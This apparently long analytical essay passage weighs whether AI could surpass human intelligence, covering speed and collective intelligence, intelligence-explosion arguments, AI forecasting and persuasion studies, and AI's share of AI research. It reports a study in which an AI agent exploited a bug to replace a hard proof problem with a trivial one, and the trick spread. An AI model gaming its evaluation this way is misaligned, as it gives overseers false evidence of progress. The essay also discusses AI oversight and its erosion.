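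A fast thinker could use the spare time to plan experiments more cleverly. If the researcher who thinks 100 times faster also halved the waiting, the project would take 1.08 months and the overall speedup would rise to 9.3 times. Thinking a million times faster instead of 100, without reducing the waiting, adds only 4 per cent to the speedup. But Genewein and colleagues point out that even purely digital researchers would have to run larger and larger experiments and wait for the results, even if the experiments were simulations.

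*Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) distinguishes a speed explosion from an intelligence explosion. Hutter imagines digital minds in a simulated world that runs ever faster. Genewein and colleagues note that the only change these minds observe might be the physical world slowing down. Someone outside would see centuries of work appear in a day, even though the minds inside had not become more intelligent.

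### What copies can share

Bostrom's example of a collective superintelligence is "MegaEarth", a planet with today's technology and a million times as many people. If one Newton or Einstein is born for every ten billion people, about 700,000 of them would be alive there at once. Bostrom's earlier definition, from 1998, excluded collectives such as companies and the scientific community because he did not consider them intellects.

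Digital minds wouldn't need a larger planet. Genewein and colleagues list the advantages that machines have over brains and that grow with more computing power. Three of them bear on numbers:

- *Copying.* An operator can duplicate an AI system along with everything it has learned, run a thousand copies for an afternoon and then stop them.
- *Memory.* A system can hold far more in mind at once than a person can, and it can store its exact inputs and outputs for other copies to replay.
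- *Shared learning.* A model learns by making small adjustments to its internal numbers. If a thousand identical copies each work on different cases, a computer can average their adjustments and apply the result to all of them, so every copy learns from every case.

The same report notes that replaying another copy's experience may not teach a copy to make the same decisions, because the record can leave out information those decisions depended on. If a driver braked for a child whom the camera missed, the recording shows the car stopping without any visible reason.

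Copies also have to coordinate. Ten workers form 45 pairs who might need to talk to each other, and a thousand form 499,500. Human organisations deal with this with layers of managers, but lose information at each layer. Genewein and colleagues suggest that an AI chief executive could almost literally talk to every employee, which would remove some of those layers. But two copies can still make incompatible changes to the same design, and something has to choose between them. Distance also becomes a problem for very fast minds. A signal takes at least 0.067 seconds to reach the other side of the Earth, which a mind running a million times faster than ours would experience as more than 18 hours.

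Even for humans, it is hard to tell how much extra minds help. In *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading group's discussion of Bostrom's chapter, one participant estimated that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. He blamed bad organisation, since scientists can't read or even notice most of what their colleagues publish. Others replied that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. One of them, who worked on graphene, said each experiment he published had to be much more complicated than the last. He also doubted that science could shrink to its size in the 1700s and keep its present pace, which the organisational explanation seems to imply it could. The estimate is informal, but on either explanation a million times as many scientists would make far fewer than a million times as many discoveries.

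### Teams of agents and shared blind spots

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, published by Yubin Kim and colleagues in December 2025, compared single AI agents with four kinds of team on four sets of tasks, giving each the same tools and the same total allowance of text. On financial analysis, which divides easily into separate questions, a team with a coordinator scored about 81 per cent higher than a single agent. On a planning task based on the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the previous ones, every kind of team scored 39 to 70 per cent lower than a single agent. Because the allowance was fixed, these figures show the effect of dividing up the work. A company that adds computing power with every copy might do better.

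Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each copy answers 70 per cent of questions correctly and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, 11 copies will be right about 92 per cent of the time and 101 copies almost always. If they all fail on the same 30 per cent of questions, a million copies will still be right only 70 per cent of the time. Real models fall in between. More copies could have helped GPT-5 with the METR tasks it passed only some of the time, but probably not with those it always failed.

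Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how much a group of near-identical models can gain by working together. They observe that most of the gains in today's AI teams come from working in parallel, and that specialisation is often superficial, with the same model given different instructions. Human teams partly avoid this problem because their members have different training and experience.

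### Are the three forms really distinct?

Thinking faster and thinking in greater numbers bring many of the same benefits. One mind that runs ten times faster can do ten people's jobs in turn, without having to coordinate with anyone. *Superintelligence 5* argues that a fast mind can therefore do at least as well as a comparable group at nearly anything. A group can't always match a fast mind, because some tasks gain little from extra people. Ten people looking for one fact online, for example, find it only slightly sooner than one person would. The main exception to the fast mind's advantage is a group whose members know different things, though a fast mind could also try varied approaches one after another.

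Each form could also lead to the others, since a fast enough mind could presumably design a better one. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) concludes that AGI and superintelligence are the same because an AGI could achieve all three forms. But a system that could build a superintelligence is not necessarily one itself. By the paper's reasoning, people would already be superintelligent if they are going to build a superintelligence one day.

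The harder question is whether quality is anything more than speed. Sorting names into alphabetical order shows how the two can come apart. A crude method compares every name with every other, which takes about *n*² steps for *n* names. A better one sorts small groups and merges them, which takes about *n* log₂ *n*. To keep up, a machine using the crude method has to run faster by a factor of

$$\frac{n^2}{n\log_2 n} = \frac{n}{\log_2 n}$$

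For a million names the factor is about 50,000, and for a billion it is about 33 million. Enough extra speed makes up for the worse method on any one list, but no fixed amount is enough for all lists. In that sense, the better method is better in quality.

### Why fast chimpanzees would not do physics

The usual argument for quality superintelligence compares people with other animals. It has five steps:

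1. Humans do physics and chimpanzees do not.
2. Making chimpanzees a million times faster, or a million times more numerous, would not change this.
3. So human thinking is better than chimpanzee thinking in some way that speed and numbers cannot replace.
4. The human brain is probably not the best possible design, and further improvements of the same kind exist.
5. So a machine could solve problems that no number of fast humans could solve.

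Nobody can test the second step directly, but the evidence favours it. Trained chimpanzees learn some signs and tools but nothing close to algebra, and elephants have more neurons than people. However, a human raised alone wouldn't do physics either. Physics took thousands of years of language, writing and schools, so the decisive difference may be people's ability to build on what others have learned. That ability still depends on each person's brain, since a chimpanzee raised among physicists learns no physics. The third step therefore still holds, but it now refers specifically to this ability. The fourth step becomes less certain, because people have already crossed the threshold of being able to learn anything that others can explain, and there may be no similar threshold left to cross.

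In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch calls humans "universal explainers", meaning that they can understand anything that can be explained. He draws a comparison with computers. A pocket calculator can do only certain sums, but a computer that can run any program differs from a better one only in speed and memory. Deutsch thinks the human ability to explain things became universal in a similar way. A machine might therefore think faster than people and remember more, but people could make up the difference with time and equipment. He regards the idea of truths forever beyond human understanding as little better than a belief in the supernatural.

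The comparison with computers doesn't prove that people could understand anything a superintelligence could. A person could follow a superintelligence's program by hand without understanding what it achieved. The philosopher John Searle made this point in 1980 by imagining a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book, without knowing any Chinese. Deutsch's stronger evidence is that people have already gone far beyond the tasks they evolved for. But this is weaker than it looks, because people wouldn't necessarily recognise a subject they couldn't understand.

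### Closed minds and short lives

The philosopher Colin McGinn thinks there are things humans could never understand, even with more time. In a 1989 paper he called a mind *cognitively closed* to a theory if its ways of forming concepts could never lead it to understand that theory. Monkeys are closed to theories of electrons, and McGinn thinks humans are closed to whatever explains how brains produce consciousness.

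Daniel Dennett, another philosopher, objected that the monkey can't understand the question about electrons, whereas people understand questions about consciousness well enough to argue over them. This weakens the comparison, but people who can ask a question may still be unable to understand the answer. The lack of an agreed theory of consciousness after centuries is as consistent with McGinn's view as with the view that the problem is merely hard. McGinn's claim could be true, but nobody has shown that it is true of any particular subject.

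A less ambitious reply to Deutsch is to accept that humans are universal in principle but question how much difference that makes. People can keep only a handful of items in mind at once, and they die, so an explanation that takes 10,000 years to follow is out of their reach. They also make mistakes. If someone slips once in 10,000 steps, the chance of getting through 100,000 steps without an error is about one in 22,000. Checking and repeating the work can fix this, as one participant in *Superintelligence 5* notes, but it takes still more time. Another participant points out that carrying out a procedure is much easier than finding the right one. A monkey with an unimaginably fast computer might know that it wanted bananas but would have no idea what to program.

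### A proof of 200 terabytes

Long computer proofs are a good test of this dispute. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek worked out how far the whole numbers can be coloured red or blue without giving the same colour to all three numbers of any set such as 3, 4 and 5, where 3² + 4² = 5². Their program found a colouring that works up to 7,824 and proved that none works up to 7,825. The proof took 800 processor cores about two days and filled 200 terabytes.

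At 25 characters a second, a person would need about 250,000 years to read the proof. A mind a million times faster would check every step in three months, but it probably still couldn't explain why the limit is 7,825. Checking the proof shows that the result is true, but understanding it would also mean being able to do things such as pick out the steps that matter, shorten the argument or predict what happens with three colours. By that standard the program didn't understand its proof either, so the case doesn't support McGinn, and a shorter explanation may not exist.

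Newer proofs are more interesting because general-purpose AI systems wrote them. Genewein and colleagues mention a single batch of hundreds of mathematical manuscripts by an OpenAI system, many with formal proofs in Lean. If such a system could use an idea from one of these proofs to solve new problems, and mathematicians who had studied the proof for years could not, that would be evidence of better thinking. Mathematicians' failure to follow a proof within a few weeks of its appearance would not be, since they may not have had time to study it.

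### What would tell better thinking from faster thinking

Researchers could give people and a machine the same problems, then allow the people more time, assistants and notes. If the machine is merely faster, the people's results should climb until they match it. If it thinks better, their results should level off below the machine's, or the extra time they need should keep growing as the problems get harder, as it does with the crude way of sorting names. By this test, the AI agents that beat people on RE-Bench at two hours but lost to them at 32 were thinking faster than people but not better.

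The test can't show that people would never catch up, because another year might always be enough. Teaching offers a quicker check. In a 2023 paper, Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted ideas from AlphaZero that were missing from human chess games and showed examples to four grandmasters. All four then did better on new positions that called for the same ideas. The sample was very small, and practice may explain some of the improvement. Still, Deutsch would predict this result, because the grandmasters could learn at least some of what the machine had found. None of them can play like AlphaZero, however, and nobody knows whether more lessons would be enough.

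## Whether better decisions lead on to surpassing human intelligence

People who expect machines to surpass human intelligence often have a path like this in mind:

1. Machines make better decisions than people in one domain.
2. They do so in most domains.
3. They do better than the best humans, and than the organisations those humans work in.
4. Machines improve machines, and their lead over people grows.

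Each step needs its own evidence, because a machine can complete one without reaching the next. The order isn't fixed either, because machines might become very good at designing better machines while they are still poor at other kinds of work.

### From one domain to many

Chess engines, like Burgess's parole checklist, were making better decisions than people decades ago but have not gone on to surpass human intelligence. They have become far stronger since Deep Blue, but only because their programmers improved how they search and evaluate chess positions, which doesn't help with other tasks such as reading a lease.

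DeepMind's AlphaZero came closer to breadth in 2017, because one fairly general learning method mastered chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. But DeepMind trained a separate, narrow network for each game, and the one that played chess could not play Go.

Language models, by contrast, learn to predict the next word in text on every subject. Predicting the next word of a court judgment takes some knowledge of law, and predicting the next line of a program takes some knowledge of programming, so one training process improves many abilities at once. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, scores rose on seven of the ten abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues measured and fell on none.

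Whether better decisions spread from one domain to others depends on how the machine learned to make them. They have spread impressively in work on text and code, but less so where nobody can check the answer quickly. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) separate "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve AI algorithms, from "broad" ones, which produce economic output. They think the narrow kind could advance well ahead of the broad kind, perhaps along with mathematics and most programming, because results in these fields are easy to verify. METR's November results are consistent with this view, since models that could do a week of checkable work failed at designing useful tests.

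### What a perfect forecast is worth

Some limits on decisions have nothing to do with intelligence. The concert organiser who books an open field, with an 80 per cent chance of dry weather, can expect to earn $80,000. If she knew the weather in advance, she would book the field for a dry day and the hall for a wet one, and her expected profit, in thousands of dollars, would be

$$0.8 \times 100 + 0.2 \times 45 = 89$$

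No adviser, however intelligent, can improve her choice between the three venues by more than about 11 per cent. To help her more, an adviser would have to think of a venue that isn't on the list, such as a field whose owner will put up a marquee at a day's notice. Much of the value of a very intelligent adviser probably comes from finding new options.

Perfect forecasts are also often impossible. A common way to score a forecaster is to take the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose an event has a 30 per cent chance of happening, given everything that anyone could know. A forecaster who gives it a probability of *q* will have an average error of

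$$0.3(1-q)^2 + 0.7q^2 = 0.21 + (q-0.3)^2$$

Someone who says 40 per cent has an average error of 0.22, while a perfect forecaster, who says 30 per cent, has an average error of 0.21. A superintelligence could remove the difference of 0.01 but not the remaining 0.21.

However, which errors are unavoidable depends on what the forecaster can find out. Weather forecasters have extended their useful range by roughly a day per decade, so some of the errors that looked like chance in 1980 came from ignorance. But such progress gets harder when small errors grow exponentially. If errors in a chaotic system double every two days, measuring its starting state a thousand times more accurately extends the forecast by only about 20 days.

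### A tie between people and forecasting machines

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor believe that human experts are already near such limits in many fields. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans worked in teams with simple tools. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their self-interest. They think chess is unusual because people lose to computers mainly by being slower, and speed seldom matters as much in other fields.

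By mid-2026 the best AI forecasters had roughly caught up with the best human forecasters. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) describes the spring round of the Metaculus Cup, a tournament of about fifty forecasting questions, such as who would win the Nepali elections. Humans came first and second, and an AI system from the start-up Preseen came third. Luck matters a lot with so few questions, and partway through the summer round Preseen's system ranked about 40th.

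The same article estimates that the best systems would score about 31 on Metaculus's scale, compared with 36 for top professionals, and gain about 0.9 points a month. At that rate, they would match the professionals in under six months. The estimate is shaky because it extends a trend line and then adds nine months of progress to account for the software that forecasting companies build around a model.

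A tie between machines and human forecasters doesn't settle the dispute, because it would occur both if the humans were close to the limit and if machines were passing the human level on their way up. Astral Codex Ten makes this point and predicts that the answer will be fairly clear within a year and decisive within two.

Machines that forecast only as well as people could still improve many decisions, because they are cheap enough to use on questions that few people would pay a team of experts to spend weeks on. One system, for example, took five minutes and $8 to estimate a 7 per cent chance that Americans will catch half as many colds by 2040. A second system estimated 8.8 per cent, and a human expert estimated between 5 and 10 per cent.

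### World-champion debaters against AI

The evidence on persuasion is much stronger. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the main design, a member of the British public rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics.

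The human side included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the policies themselves, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Most later returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said in their place.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion, compared with the control group | AI's lead |
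|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The last lead comes from only one study, so it isn't exactly comparable with the others. No human persuader in the first two studies had an individual estimate as high as the AI's average.

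Speed explains most of the difference. The AI systems wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The restricted AI also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion well, and better than the number of *accurate* claims did. In Bostrom's terms, the AI surpassed the debaters in speed but not in quality. Its lead can still matter outside an experiment, where nobody has to slow it down.

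In the last experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 6.6 pence. About four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. Five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

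*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, describes their empirical predictions on forecasting and persuasion as already falsified or soon to be. That is too strong for persuasion. Changing one's mind about a policy requires no sacrifice, and Narayanan and Kapoor had already noted that people often give to charity voluntarily, so nobody has yet tested their prediction. But the experiments count against their reason for making it. They thought people were close to the limit in persuasion and that speed made little difference in most areas, but speed made nearly all the difference in these experiments.

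Even a machine that beat every debater would not have beaten a political party, which also chooses candidates, raises money and decides whom to talk to. Individual contests therefore provide only part of the evidence for the third step.

### The last invention

Good's ultraintelligent machine surpasses everybody at all intellectual activities, including designing machines. It could therefore design better machines than people can, and those machines could design still better ones. Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would be left far behind. Skill at persuasion doesn't have this effect, because being persuasive doesn't make a machine better at becoming more persuasive.

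El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025), in *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?*, recount Good's best-known conclusion, that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make. Good added a condition, which people often leave out, that the machine be docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

A machine would only need to surpass people at designing AI systems to start the process, which is less than Good assumed. But Good compared his machine with any one person, and building an advanced AI system takes thousands of people. A machine could therefore be a better designer than each of them and still be unable to improve on what they had made together. Good also gave no reason to think that each improvement would make the next one easy enough for the process to continue.

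### Chalmers's version, premise by premise

In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers set out the argument more carefully. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as people, "AI+" for one that is more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

1. There will be AI before long.
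2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. He also makes an exception in each premise for *defeaters*, such as a disaster, a lack of interest in building the machines, or a successful effort to stop them.

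Chalmers supports the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to emulate. He also argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers should be able to produce it too. Someone who thinks intelligence depends on more than the workings of the brain could reject the premise, but it is much less controversial now than it was in 2010.

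The second premise depends on how people first reach AI. Chalmers expects them to use an *extendible* method, meaning one they can improve to get more intelligence. Having children isn't extendible, because parents reliably produce human intelligence but can't get superhuman children by trying harder. Copying a brain in detail might not be extendible either. Training larger models looks extendible because their ability has risen with computing power for years, but this doesn't show that the method will keep working above the human level.

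Most of the disagreement is about the third premise. Chalmers bases it on the *proportionality thesis*, that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a machine that is 10 per cent more intelligent than its designers can design a successor 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, and so on, the sequence eventually reaches AI++. He suspects that the gains might even grow, since Alan Turing was only a fairly small amount more intelligent than an average person, yet he designed a computer while the average person designs nothing of importance. One example is weak evidence for such a general claim, and Turing also had a mathematical education that most people of his time lacked.

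"10 per cent more intelligent" has no clear meaning either, because scales like IQ have no zero. Chalmers therefore offered a version of the argument that doesn't require a single scale of intelligence. It requires some capacity *G* such that an increase in *G* brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems with *G*. It also requires *G* to rise roughly in step with another capacity, *H*, that people care about, such as scientific ability.

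Skill at AI research is the obvious candidate for *G*. This version is better than the original because it makes explicit the remaining question of whether machines that become extremely good at AI research also become good at everything else. The same question arises with Cunningham and colleagues' narrow and broad capabilities.

### Chollet and Thorstad on why progress might slow

Two years before he proposed his efficiency definition, Chollet argued against the idea in his essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017). In his view, a person's intelligence comes from a body, an upbringing, tools and a culture as well as a brain, so improving the brain alone would soon stop helping. As evidence, he pointed out that most people with exceptionally high IQs achieve nothing exceptional.

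If Yudkowsky is right that all human brains are nearly the same, comparing clever people with average ones shows little about what a much larger difference in intelligence would do. Comparing humans with chimpanzees is more informative, since chimpanzees raised by humans don't learn algebra.

Chollet also observed that no person has ever designed anything more intelligent than themselves, because progress comes from civilisation as a whole. That is a good reason to compare machines with organisations. But an AI company is a small part of civilisation, and if machines could do every job in an AI company, many copies of them could form a new one. His remaining argument is harder to answer. Science already improves itself, since discoveries lead to better instruments and methods, yet in his view it makes roughly steady progress while the number of scientists and their spending grow exponentially.

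*Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), by the philosopher David Thorstad, disputes the claim that machine intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate until it far exceeds human intelligence. Thorstad regards this claim as extraordinary and thinks it needs much better evidence than its supporters have given. He notes that good ideas become harder to find as a field matures, and that hardware runs into physical limits, since nobody can make a transistor smaller than an atom. Large increases in inputs have also produced modest increases in ability, as in chess, where computing power had to grow exponentially for ratings to rise at a steady rate.

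Whether the chess example shows a slowdown depends on the unit used to measure ability. Each additional 400 rating points multiplies a player's odds of beating a fixed opponent by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds. Someone who measured ability by the odds would see no slowdown.

The best-known evidence that ideas get harder to find comes from computer chips, where keeping up the usual rate of improvement takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Genewein and colleagues reply that this would be a small obstacle for artificial researchers, since a company can start 18 times as many copies by moving computing power from other uses or buying more. They estimate that *effective compute* (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) grows about tenfold a year. On that trend, 18 times as many copies would cost no more to run after about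 15 months.

That growth rate includes rising investment, which people supply. Algorithms improve about threefold a year, and at that rate alone the same increase would take about 2.6 years. This is still much faster than training people, but Thorstad could answer that he expects better algorithms to become harder to find.

Bottlenecks are a separate problem, and copies don't remove them. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI makes one of them 100 times cheaper but can't improve the other. The total cost falls from 1 to

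$$0.5 + \frac{0.5}{100} = 0.505$$

so the whole gain is a factor of slightly less than two. Cunningham and colleagues expect improvements of this kind to cause "growth spurts", in which progress speeds up for a while and then stalls until AI can also help with the part that is holding it back. Experiments that take a fixed time cause a similar delay.

### Ten per cent a generation

Much of the dispute comes down to whether each generation of machines improves on the last by as much as the last improved on its predecessor. If *r* is the gain from one generation to the next, ability after *n* generations, starting from 1, is

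$$A_n = (1+r_1)(1+r_2)\cdots(1+r_n)$$

Three patterns that all start with a gain of 10 per cent end up very far apart.

| Gain in each generation | After 10 generations | After 50 generations | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% every time | 2.6 times | 117 times | No limit |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on (10% divided by the generation's number) | 1.33 times | 1.56 times | No limit, but about 620 generations to double |
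| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% and so on (half as much each time) | 1.21 times | 1.21 times | Never passes about 1.21 times |

Machines would be improving machines in all three cases, but only the first would be called an explosion. The proportionality thesis is in effect the claim that the first row is correct. The two slower patterns are identical for the first two generations, so an observer could not tell them apart at the start.

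The table leaves out time. If the first generation takes a year and every later one takes a year too, the 50 generations in the top row take 50 years. But suppose more capable machines also work faster, so that each generation takes 1/1.1 as long as the one before. The total time for any number of generations then stays below

$$1 + \frac{1}{1.1} + \frac{1}{1.1^2} + \cdots = 11 \text{ years}$$

and 50 generations take 10.9 years. Mathematically, ability becomes infinite within 11 years. In reality something would slow the process first, and Genewein and colleagues expect growth to follow an S-shaped curve, as it usually does in finite systems. How far up the curve would flatten is unknown, and it could be slightly above the human level or enormously far above it.

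### Other routes to superintelligence

Machines could still surpass people even if Thorstad is right about an intelligence explosion, because recursive self-improvement is only one of the four pathways from AGI to superintelligence that Genewein and colleagues describe.

- *Scaling* means continuing to increase computing power, data and the size of models. If effective compute grew tenfold a year for a decade, developers could run ten billion copies of a system for every one they can run now.
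- *Paradigm shifts* are new kinds of AI, such as systems that keep learning after training or that run on quite different hardware. These are almost impossible to predict.
- *Collectives* are groups of AI systems that can do together what none of them can do alone. People might organise them deliberately, or they might develop through markets in which AI systems trade services.
- *Recursive improvement* includes more than machines rewriting their own code. Machines can also produce better training data for their successors, as AlphaZero did by playing against itself, or divide up work so efficiently that they free resources for further growth.

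The pathways can reinforce each other, and scaling and collectives together might be enough even if no individual machine becomes a genius. The same report lists seven obstacles and suggests a possible remedy for each.

| Obstacle | What might overcome it |
|---|---|
| Good training data runs out | Simulations, practice and data that AI systems generate |
| Money, chips and energy can't keep up | Revenue from AI, new infrastructure and greater efficiency |
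| Large neural networks turn out to be insufficient | Research into new methods, with help from existing AI |
| Research gets harder | More capable and more numerous artificial researchers |
| AI systems can't form new concepts | Learning from direct interaction with the world, or large groups of systems |
| Nobody can evaluate superhuman work fast enough | AI systems that create tests and assist human judges |
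| Governments or companies deliberately slow down | Economic and military competition may override this |

The obstacle about concepts is most relevant to whether machines can surpass people in quality. Alexander Lerchner, who co-wrote the report, suspects that models trained on human writing can only recombine ideas that people have already had. The report considers it highly improbable that a modern model trained on an equally large amount of text written before Newton would have arrived at general relativity. That seems right, but hardly any human of that time would have done so either. It took people more than two centuries of experiments and mathematics after Newton, and a fair test would give the machine a comparable opportunity.

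Evaluation may be the more immediate obstacle, because machines that improve themselves need a reliable measure of improvement. Genewein and colleagues describe a study in which a group of AI agents was proving mathematical conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found a bug that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread through the group. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and staged a boycott. Without such objectors, an automated score would have shown rapid progress in mathematics when there was none.

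### How much AI research AI already does

In 2025 El Louadi and Ben Romdhane wrote that no existing design allowed anyone to observe autonomous self-improvement. That is still true if "autonomous" means without human involvement, but AI systems now do a substantial part of the work of developing AI. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February.

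Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so the exact figure warrants caution, but only a large error in the trend would change the general picture. More importantly, the company found no sustained twofold acceleration in its progress. The two findings are compatible because if AI takes over the easiest quarter of the work while people still do the parts that delay the rest, progress will speed up only modestly, as in the training example above.

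There is some evidence that machines are also improving at the harder parts. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison of research decisions by Anthropic's staff and by Claude models. Models from 2025 did better than the humans half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. But choosing between possible next steps is only part of research judgement, and Anthropic again had an interest in the result.

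Cunningham and colleagues also try to work out how strong the feedback would have to be to sustain itself. Their condition for a *self-sustaining acceleration*, one that continues without more human researchers or more computing power, multiplies three quantities:

$$\frac{g_A}{g_R} \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

- The first is the return to research, meaning how fast algorithms improve (*g*<sub>A</sub>) relative to how fast research effort grows (*g*<sub>R</sub>). Both have roughly tripled each year, so it is about 1.
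- The second is how much research effort effectively rises when AI becomes more capable. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.
- The third is how much capability rises when algorithms improve. A 1 per cent gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index, which gives a value of 6.5.

The condition holds if one more point on the index makes AI research at least 15 per cent more productive, because 1/6.5 is about 0.15. For comparison, one point separates Claude Opus 4.8 from Opus 4.7.

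To estimate the actual figure, they start from a survey in which Anthropic's staff said that Claude made them about four times as productive. Opus 4.8 is 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when the benefit of AI to engineers was still doubtful. A fourfold gain spread over 16 points is

$$4^{1/16} \approx 1.09$$

or 9 per cent per point. At that rate, a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms would raise research productivity by about 0.6 per cent. That would lead to a further improvement of about 0.6 per cent, then one of about 0.35 per cent, and so on until the effect died away. The feedback would make progress faster than it would otherwise be, but people would have to keep adding researchers and computers to maintain it.

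Cunningham and colleagues call this a rough calculation and think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would put the true feedback further below the threshold. But the 9 per cent is an average over more than a year, and the benefit per point has probably been rising. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the latest eight points, each would have added 19 per cent, which is above the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to its own coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months, so the most recent points may well matter more. The companies could reduce the uncertainty by publishing how much each new model speeds up their research and how they divide their spending between staff, experiments and running AI agents.

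## Whether AI differs in kind from earlier technologies

Economists call steam power, electricity and the computer *general-purpose technologies*. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg, who made the term standard in the 1990s, meant a technology that spreads through most of the economy, keeps improving, and prompts further inventions in the industries that adopt it. Hardly anyone in the debate about AI denies that it is a general-purpose technology, but they disagree about whether it also does something that no other has done.

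Any two machines can be described in a way that makes them differ in kind, so it is more useful to ask which lessons from earlier technologies would no longer hold for AI. In the past, people still made the inventions and decided what the machines were for. Most workers who lost one kind of job eventually found another, and income per head in the United States grew by roughly 2 per cent a year before, during and after electrification. Each of four well-known arguments gives a reason to expect AI to break one of these patterns.

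### A machine that invents

The loom took over manual work and the calculator took over one mental operation, but people invented both and later invented their successors. AI could take over the inventing, which is why Good expected his machine to be the last invention people needed to make. Late in 2026, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, similarly wrote in a post that AI could soon "become the greatest contributor of progress across nearly every field", according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. The argument assumes that inventions come from a general ability to think, that machines can acquire this ability, and that no earlier technology supplied any of it.

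The last assumption is doubtful. Writing let people follow arguments too long to hold in their heads. Printing let readers compare rival astronomical tables and see that they disagreed. The mathematician Laplace said that logarithms doubled the life of astronomers by shortening their calculations. Until the mid-twentieth century, "computer" was a job title for a person who did calculations. The scientific method is a better counterexample because it is a procedure for making discoveries. In 1957 the economist Zvi Griliches called hybrid corn the invention of a method of inventing, because breeders could use the same technique to produce a new variety for each region.

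Technologies that speed up invention are therefore not new, but people still had to do the thinking in all of these cases. Libraries helped people make discoveries, and the scientific method gave them a way to test hypotheses they had come up with themselves. A machine that picked a question, tested its ideas and recognised a good answer would be able to keep inventing without people.

Current systems can't yet do this reliably. In *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor list their case studies from August 2026 under the title "AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research", though there were only two. Narayanan mentions limits in creativity and judgement, which he says developers might overcome in the near future. The argument describes a real difference between earlier technologies and AI systems that nobody has built.

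### Agents and tools

The historian Yuval Noah Harari argues in *Nexus* (2024) that AI is the first technology that is an agent and not a tool, because it can make decisions and come up with ideas by itself. A printing press can't choose which book to print, and an atom bomb can't decide whom to kill or design a better bomb.

Some older machines do act without anyone telling them to. A thermostat turns on the heating in an empty house, and a landmine goes off with no soldier present. Automated trading probably contributed to the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within the hour. But these machines follow a fixed rule that somebody wrote, whereas an AI agent finds its own way to a goal, so Harari's claim is true in this narrower form. In the simulated conference that Genewein and colleagues describe, an agent swapped a hard problem for a trivial one without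 being told to.

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor object that the people who deploy a system choose how much autonomy it gets. They can audit it before use, monitor it so that a human steps in when it behaves oddly, install circuit breakers like those that halt trading when the stock market falls, or give it access only to what its task requires. Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to do this out of self-interest, because a badly controlled AI would make too many expensive mistakes. They cite the self-driving car industry, which Waymo now leads after a cautious approach, while the more aggressive Cruise lost its licence.

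However, competition may force a company to stop supervising its AI agents if a rival's unsupervised agents do the same work for a tenth of the price. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that American regulators have stopped this kind of competition before, in steamboats, meatpacking and aviation. But their analysis excludes military AI. This is a large omission, because rival governments have no regulator above them, and a commander who waits for human approval may lose to one who doesn't.

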